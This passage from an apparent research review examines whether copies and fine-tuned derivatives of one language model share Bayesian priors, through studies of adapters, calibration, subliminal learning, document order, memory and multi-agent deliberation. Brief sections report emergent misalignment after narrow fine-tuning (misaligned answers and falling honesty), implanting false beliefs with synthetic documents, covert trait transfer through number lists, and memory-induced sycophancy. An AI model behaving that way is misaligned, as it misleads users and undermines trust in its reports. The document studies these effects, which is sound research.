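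Many developers fine-tune a model by freezing its weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. This is cheaper and lets one base model serve many purposes, each with its own adapter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze their models at the latest branching point and trained pairs of adapters on the remaining text, again in different orders. The spread between adapters was two to four times smaller than between full copies that had branched at the same point, and 9% to 18% of the spread between independent runs.

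Part of this difference may come from the adapters' training, which used a different optimisation method as well as fewer weights. The adapters were also worse at the task. Even two pooled adapters had a higher loss than one full copy that had continued training. The small spread between adapters therefore did not mean their errors were small, because they shared more of their mistakes than the full copies did.

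A developer might try to restore the lost spread by rewarding a copy for differing from the original. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues got 2.3 to 2.7 times as much spread this way, but the models' own predictions got worse by nearly the same amount, and their pooled prediction was hardly better than before. Disagreement produced by such training adds little information about the text.

Attention patterns give further evidence that a shared training run matters. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models distribute attention, the weight a network gives to earlier tokens, over the same documents. Base models and their fine-tuned versions had an average agreement of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, while pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed averaged 0.82. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the seed pairs were scored on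 longer stretches of text, and the study compared attention rather than the models' probabilities. Still, fine-tuning appears to have changed attention in these models less than a different seed would have.

The branching and adapter results suggest that two derivatives of one base model should have much closer priors than two models that only trained on the same text. But in those experiments, both copies then processed the same remaining text, whereas developers who fine-tune one copy for programming and another for medicine give them different material and reward different answers.

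## Does fine-tuning give copies of one model different priors?

Developers fine-tune copies of a base model to make them behave differently, so the copies' credences will probably differ too. Whether they have different priors depends on what the training changed.

### What further training does

The two main kinds of fine-tuning are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy sample answers, and reinforcement learning, which makes the model's own answers more likely when a person or a program scores them highly. Developers can use either method to change all of a model's weights or to train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. The most common adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a layer's weight matrix *W* with *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* is their shorter dimension and α scales the change. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns,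 an adapter with *r* = 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer.

Any of these methods could change a model's stated credence by adding facts, changing how the model weighs evidence, or changing only what it states. Suppose a base model gives a bridge a 0.2 chance of closing next year, and 0.5 after reading a report of cracks. The report moves the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, multiplying them by 4. Developers make three derivatives of the model, and all three output 0.8 after reading the report.

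| Model | States without the report | States with the report | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| Derivative trained on the bridge's repair records | 0.5 | 0.8 | Information |
| Derivative trained to find cracks alarming | 0.2 | 0.8 | Weighing |
| Derivative trained to be dramatic, which writes 0.8 once its credence reaches 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Report |

The copy fine-tuned on the records still multiplies its odds by 4. It behaves as the base model would if it had read the records, so the two can have a common prior, and showing the base model the records would remove the difference between their odds.

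The alarmed derivative, which multiplies its odds by 16, has a different prior from the base model, and the two would still disagree if they shared everything they had read. The exception is a derivative whose training data included many old crack reports and what happened to the bridges afterwards. It learned to weigh cracks more heavily from those cases, and the base model might weigh them the same way after seeing the same data.

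The dramatic derivative has the base model's credences but states the same numbers as the alarmed derivative. A bet could distinguish them. If someone offers each a 65-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the bridge closes, the alarmed derivative should buy it and the dramatic one should decline, provided that its choices follow its credence. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a model's internal activations, might also detect that the dramatic derivative's credence is 0.5, though it states 0.8.

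### Facts that training adds

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how thoroughly a model adopts a false claim from fine-tuning. For each of 24 claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with the claim and trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Except with the most absurd claims, the model usually applied the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven. It also defended the claim in debates with another model. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classed the new claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

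Putting a plausible claim in the prompt also changed the model's answers, but the model often abandoned it under challenge. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have changed more than what the model reports. Its effect was less consistent for absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text, so no single credence explains both behaviours.

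Slocum and colleagues counted how often the models' answers fitted the false claim, so their results don't show whether the models' probabilities moved as far as conditioning would require. One result suggests the probabilities didn't. An agent that conditions should lower its credence sharply on learning that its recent training taught it something false, but this warning lowered the models' belief in the claims only slightly.

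### Different weight for the same evidence

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some prompts stated that AI had written 20% of the texts in the study, and others said 80%. Going from 20% to 80% should multiply an ideal observer's odds that a text is by an AI by 16. The base models multiplied their odds by between 1.2 and 4 on average. Five of the six fine-tuned models multiplied theirs by between about 40 and 56,000, and the sixth model's odds hardly changed.

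Part of this may be a change of scale, because the fine-tuned models also gave more extreme odds for the texts. Relative to the differences a model made between texts, the stated base rate gained weight in five of the six families. When Laubrock tried a different wording on three families, the base rate gained relative weight in only one. Stretching the scale is closer to changing how a model reports its odds, while giving the base rate more weight relative to the texts changes how it weighs the two.

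The models also responded differently to the same evidence. Laubrock measured how well a model's odds separated AI texts from human ones. A score of 0 is chance, and a negative score means that human texts tended to get the higher odds of being AI. On newspaper extracts, the base model OLMo 3 7B scored 0.60, a derivative with supervised fine-tuning for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.08, and another derivative fine-tuned for conversation scored −0.28. The test used only 103 extracts from 14 articles.

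A small part of the training data can cause such a difference. Laubrock trained adapters for one base model on the same 20,000 conversations and varied only about 2,000 added judgments of who wrote a news article. Correct labels improved the model's answers on newspaper extracts and textbook summaries but reversed its answers on chat messages, because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. The labels were accurate for news, but how far they should bear on chats depends on the prior, just as Omar's prior determined what he learned about one coin from tosses of another.

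In the two models where Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions, the difference from the middle layers on lay in how they processed the question that followed the text. Swapping the states for the text itself had almost no effect. Probes could also tell AI texts from human ones in every model, even where the answers were no better than chance. But a probe trained on correct labels shows only that the model's activations contain the information, not that the model believes it. A simple word-frequency classifier, which has no beliefs, separated the chat messages better than the typical probe did.

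*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* comes closer to separating a model's beliefs from how it uses them. It compares two derivatives of Gemma-2 9B on a task with five rounds. In each round, the model recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which flight the user prefers. The derivative trained to copy an ideal Bayesian's recommendations matched them 84% of the time, while the one trained on the users' true choices matched them 69% of the time.

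The researchers used probes to decode each derivative's beliefs about the user's tastes, then calculated the best flight exactly from those beliefs. The scores became 86% and 78%, so about half of the original 15-point gap remained. Because the calculation was the same for both derivatives, the remaining gap suggests that they had drawn different conclusions from the same choices. The rest of the original gap came from how well each derivative used its beliefs.

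Probes can also mislead here. When the researchers inserted new beliefs into the activations, the Bayesian-trained derivative changed its recommendations appropriately, scoring 0.77 (chance is 0.5). The other derivative scored 0.52, so its recommendations may hardly have depended on the beliefs the probe decoded.

### Confidence that outruns knowledge

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. In Gemma 3 4B, the gap rose from 6 points to 38.

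The instruction-tuned models were also more confident in the same answer when the transcript presented it as their own rather than the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for the models' confidence. This extra confidence made calibration worse, though a model might have reason to trust itself more than a user.

Reinforcement learning can push stated probabilities up or down without teaching the model anything about the questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied rewards for a model that answers a question and states a confidence *c*. One reward pays *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is

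*c* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *c*),

which is highest when *c* = *p*. Honesty is therefore the best policy, but errors in the two directions have different costs. At *p* = 0.7, stating 0.9 costs 0.13 of expected reward, and stating 0.5 costs only 0.05. Other rewards in the study are also highest at *c* = *p* but punish understatement more. Models trained with the two sorts of reward tended towards underconfidence and overconfidence respectively. Two copies of one model could thus practise on the same questions and come to state different probabilities.

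A change in the order of a model's probabilities can sometimes show that training changed more than how the model reports its beliefs, because stretching or shifting every number leaves the order the same. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, training with rewards for honest probabilities improved both calibration and the model's ability to separate supported claims from unsupported ones. Telling the model to start from a prior of 0.5 helped only somewhat. The training therefore seems to have changed how the model judged the evidence, but some of the improvement may come from finer reporting, because the untrained models used only a handful of different numbers.

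### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

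A derivative's answers can change on questions that its training data never touched, but this does not show that its credences changed. A model that recommends a reckless investment may have become too optimistic about it, or it may assign the same odds as before and no longer try to help the user. Aumann would count the second as a change in tastes. The drop in honesty also makes the derivative's stated probabilities a poor guide to its credences. When the researchers adjusted its activations along an "honesty" direction they had found in the original model, its honesty score rose to between 75% and 79%, so the original model's representation of honesty had evidently survived the training.

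The starting model influences where misalignment appears after narrow fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before this training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards.

### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove anything except numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the lists. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

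Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer failed when teacher and student came from different base models, and others have confirmed it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a love of cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models in both directions and found no transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the skill of counting letters. A Qwen student trained on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved by 32.5 percentage points in the strongest set-up. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

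The failure has exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) ran thousands of experiments on small base models and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did.

| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
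| Pythia: starting weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: the order of the text, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: neither starting weights nor text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Neither: one is Pythia and the other OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out students that did not beat the controls, so it overstates the typical effect. Transfer between different models occurred in these experiments but was much weaker than transfer within the same model. The same-model advantage disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its number lists. Those probabilities cover the animal names, and removing the names from the training signal sharply reduced the transfer.

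The number-list results suggest that copies of one model share detailed, arbitrary associations that other models mostly lack, such as a link between certain numbers and cats. If two copies associate the same observations with the same hidden causes, that is some reason to think they would weigh evidence alike. But the results are weak evidence about credences, because a favourite animal is a taste and the student does not infer any fact about the world from the lists.

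The code is also imprecise. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on data from teachers with the same base model and measured 30 possible preferences at a time. In 75% of cases, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could make a student favour green. Developers who train several derivatives on one teacher's output could therefore make them more alike in unintended ways.

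The effect can also depend on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using an adapter of width 32 and Qwen's standard opening instructions. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same instructions, but in only 13% without them, close to the 9% before training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, though Tang and colleagues did get it that way in a small model. A derivative can evidently behave like the base model in one context and differently in another, so a test with a single prompt may miss a change or exaggerate it.

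### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare the probabilities that several derivatives of one base model give to the same open questions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that forecasts from the same or similar commercial models are highly correlated, but they did not study derivatives of a known base. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) tested whether two derivatives of one base, Llama-3.1 and Tülu, reproduced the direction of 141 differences between groups of people. Post-training raised Llama-3.1's score by 16 points over the shared base, while Tülu's score showed no clear change.

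Researchers could run the missing experiment with public models. OLMo 3 7B has one derivative for reasoning, one for conversation, and one made by reinforcement learning alone. They would need several hundred yes-or-no questions about events later than any of the models' training data. Each model would answer every question with no documents, with one relevant report, with a different report, and with both. They would read each model's probability from the tokens, as Dhayalkar did, and average over several wordings. They would also offer each model tickets at various prices. The base model would need worked examples in its context to take part.

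Suppose two fine-tuned copies assign different probabilities to the same claim. If the difference disappears when both receive the facts that either learned in training, it came from a difference in information. If it remains, and the same piece of evidence multiplies their odds by different amounts, they weigh evidence differently. If they state different probabilities but make the same bets, only their stated probabilities differ. The researchers should also repeat one of the fine-tuning runs with several seeds. If a new seed alone would move either copy's probability by five points, we learn little about their training from a five-point difference between them.

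## Do context and memory give copies different priors, or only different information?

Fine-tuning gives copies different weights, but the instances in most teams of AI agents have identical weights and differ only in their contexts. On a simple view, the weights supply the prior and the context supplies the evidence. Two instances can then give different credences and still share a prior, as Ruth and Tom did.

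In the bridge example, an instance that reads the crack report multiplies its odds of closure by 4, which moves its probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Suppose another instance starts at 0.2 and reads that the council has no money for repairs, which halves its odds and moves its probability to 0.11. If they swap documents, and the two facts are independent evidence about the closure, both should double their original odds and arrive at a probability of 1/3.

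If context and memory give copies only different information, instances with the same facts in their contexts should give the same credence, apart from sampling noise. Researchers have tested this by changing the order of the documents, the role the prompt assigns, and the conversation before the question.

### The same documents in another order

Suppose both instances have both documents, but one reads the crack report first and the other reads it last, and they assign the closure probabilities of 0.36 and 0.30. Order can be evidence, for example when a search engine lists the most relevant document first. But suppose the developer shuffled the documents at random and told both instances so. A theorist could still write down a common prior that yields both probabilities, by treating the shuffled order as evidence about whether the bridge will close. This is as absurd as the case in which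 two models had to treat their random seeds as evidence about a bridge.

The order of evidence shifts credences only a little in strong models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested a strong supporting result in ten positions. GPT-5.6 Sol's credence in the claim did not clearly differ when the result came first rather than later. Claude Opus 5 gave the claim less credence when the result came first, by 0.27 decibans, or about 1.6 percentage points at even odds. When Qwen3, a smaller open model, answered without reasoning, it gave the claim about four points more credence if the result came first.

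Final answers change more often than those shifts suggest. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same passages in six orders. A model's six answers were not all the same on 13% of questions for Gemini-Pro 3.1, 23% for ChatGPT 5.5, 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 72% for the smallest Qwen model.

These counts are compatible with the credence shifts, because when two answers are nearly tied, a shift of one point can change which one the model picks. A question also counts as changed if only one of its six answers differs, so any two instances would disagree less often than the counts imply. Some questions came with passages that did not contain the answer, so the models had to guess, and some changes were sampling noise. Paruchuri and colleagues checked the noise on two Gemini models by repeating one order six times, and found that reordering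 changed the answers substantially more often than repetition did.

A random shuffle carries no information, so the differences it causes are errors in updating. A developer can reduce them without knowing which order is best. Chlon and colleagues show that the expected excess loss from using a single order equals the excess loss of the prediction averaged over all orders, plus the gain from averaging. Averaging the credences from several orders therefore helps, as averaging the two seeds' probabilities did.

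### A role in place of a fact

The instruction "you are a cautious structural engineer" contains no information about the bridge, but it might change how an instance weighs the crack report, or only which number it states. The instance may also take it as a request for what such an engineer would say. Two instances with different roles would then be answering different questions, so a difference between their numbers would not be a disagreement about the bridge.

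Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, tested roles on a factual task. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 2,368 short descriptions of specialists in European monetary policy and had it answer 50 quarterly rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each specialist. Every prompt also contained the bank's latest press release and recent economic figures. The model was just as accurate without a description.

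The roles hardly changed the forecasts. In a typical round, the simulated specialists' forecasts for the current year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the real specialists. For the following year, the figures were 0.04 and 0.24. At least half of the simulated specialists typically gave exactly the same inflation figure.

The comparison with people overstates the contrast in priors, because human forecasters also have different data and methods. Iadisernia and Camassa also filtered out descriptions that expressed a slant, such as optimism about growth or distrust of central banks, so their result concerns expertise and is little evidence about attitude. Within those limits, it supports the simple view, because instances with the same facts gave nearly the same forecasts even though their prompts described different people.

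A prompt that assigns an opinion has a much stronger effect. Researchers can usually make two instances disagree about, say, a management decision by giving them opposing personas. But being assigned a position gives an instance no additional evidence for it.

### Long conversations and saved notes

In a long conversation, the context fills up with text that may or may not be evidence. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and on requests that raised safety concerns. They then had each model complete ten rounds of discussion with another model and asked again. After a debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%.

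A model can reasonably change its mind after a debate, since the arguments may raise facts or considerations it had overlooked. To see what caused the changes, Geng and colleagues had one model persuade another using one technique at a time.

| The persuader's technique | GPT-5: positions changed | GPT-5: average move away from its first view, on a 100-point scale | Claude Sonnet 4: positions changed |
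|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7% | 29.4 | 27.2% |
| Empathy | 65.7% | 27.0 | 29.3% |
| Views of prominent people | 64.4% | 31.4 | 15.1% |
| Social norms | 62.9% | 32.7 | 22.4% |
| Values | 60.8% | 35.6 | 22.8% |

Information changed GPT-5's position most often, but it led by only seven to twelve points, and three other techniques moved GPT-5 further on the 100-point scale. If GPT-5 had responded only to facts, the lead should have been much larger. But the result is less damaging than it looks because of the questions used. What one ought to do in a dilemma depends partly on values, which Aumann would have classed with tastes, and an expert's opinion can be real evidence. Geng and colleagues also chose questions on which models from different companies tended to disagree, and positions on those may be easier to shift.

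Reading alone also changed answers. After reading up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, GPT-OSS-120B changed its position on questions such as gun control in 6.7% of cases, and Grok 4 did so in 27.2%. When models did their own research on the same figures, the rates ranged from 1.7% to 10.8%. A partisan book argues for its side whether or not that side is right, so a reader who knows this should expect its arguments and change its view little after reading them. An instance that shifts its view towards whichever book it reads is like the model that raised its credence after any report.

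Many assistants now keep notes between sessions. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term "memory-induced sycophancy" for cases where an answer that should be neutral shifts towards the user's stored beliefs or traits. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that the user need not repeat the belief, so the agent has to judge whether a stored item is evidence, a preference, out of date or irrelevant. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines the step before that, whether an agent writes a claim into its memory unprompted and later relies on it.

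Notes can also make an instance count the same evidence twice. Suppose an instance reads the crack report, moves from 0.2 to 0.5, and saves the line "about 50% likely to close". In its next session, it finds both this line and the report. If it starts from the saved 50% and multiplies the odds by 4 again, it arrives at 0.8, while a fresh instance with only the report arrives at 0.5. Swapping documents will not resolve the disagreement, because the only extra item is a number with no recorded source. Someone who saw only the two answers would conclude that the instances had different priors. The developer can prevent this by having the software save facts and their sources instead of conclusions.

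The proof that two Bayesians who exchange posteriors must eventually agree assumes that neither forgets anything. That assumption fails when software compresses a long conversation into a short note, because an instance that has only the note has lost most of the conversation. The instance can still condition correctly on what the note contains, but it may lack the fact that settled an earlier disagreement.

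### What a credence can carry

Instances with different facts could send each other everything they have read, but contexts are long, and a single number is much shorter. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested when the number is enough, using instances of one model on tasks whose right answers can be calculated exactly.

In one task, three instances each saw a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time, and all three saw the result of an inspection. Suppose the inspection alone makes a fault 60% likely, which is odds of 1.5, and all three sensors indicate a fault. Each reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each instance has odds of 3.5 and states 0.78. Multiplying the three odds together would count the inspection three times, so the formula divides by the inspection's odds twice:

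3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 / (1.5 × 1.5) ≈ 19, or a probability of 0.95.

Averaging the three credences would give only 0.78. With two Qwen models, the corrected formula gave the exact answer for all 32 combinations of readings. This shows that the instances stated accurate credences, but not that they could combine one another's, because the formula did the combining.

The formula requires the private readings to be independent given the true state of the machine. In another task, one instance saw what a customer had ordered and another saw a product's specifications, including its connector type. As with the two coins, neither could tell from its own half whether the product matched the order. Combining credences gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases. When a program passed on the facts instead, a model that read them got all 60 right. The instances had stated the correct probabilities for what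 they knew, so the errors came from sending credences instead of facts.

Chu and Shen also calculated in advance how much accuracy even perfect reporters would lose. In nine versions of another task, the loss they measured with the larger Qwen model was within 0.02 of their calculation on the logarithmic scale.

Instances can share information better if one first asks for what it needs. In one test, one instance held a table of up to 64 entries and another knew which entry mattered. When the first sent as much of the table as fitted in 64 tokens, 74 of 100 answers were correct. When the second named the entry first, all 100 were correct. Encoding the table more compactly removed the difference for tables of that size. With 1,024 entries, the whole encoded table fitted into a longer message, but the model that read it got only 22 of 25 answers right until it had more room to reason.

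Combining credences also assumes that a model weighs each document the same way whether it reads them together or separately. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tested this with a supporting result and its mirror image. If the results are independent given the claim, the pair should shift the log-odds by the sum of the two separate shifts. GPT-5.6 Sol missed that sum by 0.26 decibans on average and Claude Opus 5 by 1.55. Qwen3, answering immediately, missed it by 7.54, enough to turn 0.5 into 0.85. So one instance of a weak model that has read both documents can reach a very different credence from two instances that each read one and combined their credences correctly.

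### Three forecasters from one model

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) let models do the combining themselves. They took 202 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from a 2025 forecasting tournament. Each group of three contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, or three instances of one of them. Each member made a forecast, read all three forecasts with their reasoning, and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median. They also prepared three pieces of background information per question and gave either all three to everyone or a different one to each member.

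The table gives the logarithmic loss, on which always answering 50% would score 0.693 and lower is better.

| Group | Background information | Loss before discussion | Loss after | Change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three instances of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
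| Three instances of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

With shared information, discussion reduced the loss by about 4% for different models and did not reduce it for instances of one model. The first result is significant and the second is not, but that does not by itself show that the groups differ. If the two samples are treated as independent, however, the changes differ by 0.040 with a standard error of about 0.016, a gap that would rarely arise by chance.

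The theory predicts that instances with the same information gain nothing from discussion. Their first forecasts differ only through sampling, and the median has already removed some of that noise, so discussion can add only more noise or unwarranted confidence. Different models, however, may weigh the same facts differently, so each can learn from another's reasoning.

Instances with different information should have gained from pooling it, but they did not. The experiment could not test this properly, because the background information was of little use for forecasting. In the same-model groups, having all of it instead of none changed the loss of the first forecasts by only 0.008 (*p* = 0.83), so there was little to gain from pooling it.

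### Overconfidence and deference in a maze

The maze experiment by Shi and colleagues gave two agents information that was clearly relevant to their task. Each agent saw a map of the same six-by-six maze with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. Before each move, the agents took turns speaking for four rounds, then made the move the last speaker favoured. In one version they told each other only which move they favoured, and in another they gave a probability for every move.

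Probabilities should help, since they reveal how strongly an agent leans. For GPT-5 and two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, they were no better than bare recommendations, and GPT-4.1-mini gained only slightly. Shi and colleagues explain how stated probabilities can mislead with a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that a speaker's information supports, including what it learned from the last speaker, and let *q* be the probability the last speaker gave. The speaker reports

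*r* = 1/2 + *c*(*p* − 1/2) + λ(*q* − 1/2).

An honest speaker has *c* = 1 and λ = 0. If *c* is above 1, the speaker is overconfident. With *c* = 2, for example, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.7 and 0.7 becomes 0.9. If λ is above 0, the speaker defers to the last speaker. Since *p* already reflects *q*, a deferring speaker counts *q* twice, as the instance with the saved note counted the crack report twice.

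Deference can reverse the meaning of a message. In the three-bit example from the discussion of Aumann's theorem, Alice opens with 0.7, and Bob's bit then moves the probability to either 0.85 or 0.55. Suppose his bit counts against the action, so he should report 0.55, but he gives his own view half its proper weight (*c* = 0.5) and defers fully to Alice (λ = 1). He reports 0.5 + 0.025 + 0.2 = 0.725. Alice expects 0.85 or 0.55, takes the nearer value, 0.85, and wrongly concludes that his bit favoured the action.

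Bob's report still contains the information. If Alice knows his *c* and λ, she can solve the formula for *p* and recover 0.55. Shi and colleagues prove that in this setting a correction fitted to past outcomes recovers the right probability if it uses the previous speaker's number as well as the current one. Instances of one model share weights, so they should have similar distortions, and one correction might work for all of them.

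They fitted such a correction on 100 mazes and tested it on 30 others. For each of the four models, it at least doubled the average share of mazes solved after four rounds, compared with the raw stated probabilities. Part of this gain has little to do with communication, because the mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right and the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, the correction did about as well as a crude rule that substituted an even split between down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests that the model's stated probabilities contained some further information.

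Longer messages did not fix the problem. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano each solved almost no mazes when they received the partner's full response, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map.

### Where groups end up

If the members of a group exchanged information as Bayesians do, the group's final credence would depend on their evidence. If they merely conformed to one another, it would depend on what most of them, or the most influential of them, said at the start.

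In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) tested a standard model of the latter kind, in which everyone repeatedly averages their neighbours' opinions. The model predicts that a group settles on the average of its starting opinions, with more weight for better-connected members. They placed 20 instances of Gemini 2.0 Flash in a network, told each to begin for, against or neutral on a topic such as Bitcoin or veganism, and ran 80 rounds.

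The groups converged at the speed the averaging model predicts from the network's connections, but not to the opinion it predicts. The model correctly predicted whether a group would end up for, against or neutral 32% of the time, about the same as guessing (33%). Groups that began mostly in favour of Bitcoin often turned against it, while groups that began mostly against it tended to stay that way. On veganism, groups tended to move towards approval.

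A common prior might predict this result. If 20 instances with one prior and no private information gave up their assigned roles, they would all state that prior, wherever they had started. Simple conformity doesn't fit, because it would have preserved the starting majority. Nor does an exchange of evidence, because the starting positions were assigned and no instance had private facts to share.

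Dhayalkar's exchanges of credences count against this more favourable reading. Groups returning to a shared prior would stop there, but several small models shifted their credence in the same direction with each exchange, and the shifts added up. At two percentage points per round, a group that starts at 0.3 would reach 0.9 in thirty rounds without any member learning anything. A Bayesian can't expect its own credence to drift like this. In real groups of twelve instances, average credence in false claims, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, ended at 0.79 for Gemma-3-4B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, but at 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B.

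Changing the network's connections moved a model's final credence in the false claims by at most 0.11, whereas replacing the model moved it by up to 0.82. In simulations that used the updates measured for Qwen2.5-3B, groups with identical networks and starting credences ended at 0.30 on average if members phrased their messages assertively and at 0.61 if they hedged. These models have at most 9 billion weights, and stronger ones may drift less.

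Conversations between two instances also show signs of agreement without persuasion. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two instances of one model were given opposing personas and discussed a subjective decision for ten rounds. The researchers could predict the share of pairs in agreement at each turn to within about 7 percentage points from two fixed rates: how often disagreeing pairs come to agree and how often agreeing pairs split. Taking one more past turn into account improved the predictions by less than a point. So the chance that a pair would agree in the next turn depended little on how long the two had been arguing.

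When an instance changed its position, it stated the new one before the researchers' measure of agreement in its activations had fully shifted, as one would expect if the instance conceded first and its internal state changed afterward. The evidence is weak because the measure was noisy and reversed direction on more than half of the turns in a typical conversation. The decisions were also matters of taste, on which Bayesians have no reason to converge.

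Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, but it is consistent. Instances can state credences that carry information, which a formula or a fitted correction can extract. When they talk instead, their convergence looks more like conformity than Bayesian exchange, and they conform more to their model's own leanings than to the majority. A decisive test would give instances of a current frontier model one known piece of evidence each, let them talk, and compare their final credence with the exact posterior.

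## How wide a range of probabilities is left when copies are combined?

Copies that talk to one another often converge on a single probability for poor reasons. A designer can avoid this by collecting each copy's probability separately and keeping them all, which leaves a range of probabilities called aggregation imprecision. Researchers have measured the differences between repeated runs of one model, between models in one family, and between models from different developers. They report the results in different units, but most can be converted to a common scale.

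### Repeated runs of one model

Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They wrote prompts for 6,075 real survey responses and ran each prompt three times. About 96% of the variance in the ratings was between responses and 4% was between runs of the same prompt. The standard deviation among the three runs averaged 2.2 points, which is a better guide to the variation between runs because the 4% share depends on how varied the prompts are.

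Forecast probabilities of events vary more from run to run than ratings of optimism do. For any question, the average squared error of several forecasts equals the squared error of their average plus the variance among them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) uses this fact to explain why averaging helps, but it also lets us calculate the variance from the drop in error. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of their GPT-5.1 forecaster, which removes nine tenths of the variance between runs, the squared error fell from 0.1517 to 0.1417. The variance between runs was therefore about 0.011 and the standard deviation about 10.5 percentage points, perhaps partly because the runs' web searches found different documents.

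*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) drew five forecasts on each of 965 questions from a model trained to minimise squared error. The median of the five had an error of 0.1610, compared with 0.1648 for single forecasts. If the median behaves roughly like the average, the difference implies that forecasts on the same question had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

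By the same arithmetic, the average of a thousand runs of the GPT-5.1 forecaster would have an error of about 0.1406, hardly better than the average of ten, because averaging can't remove a mistake that every run makes.

### Why the lowest and highest answers mislead

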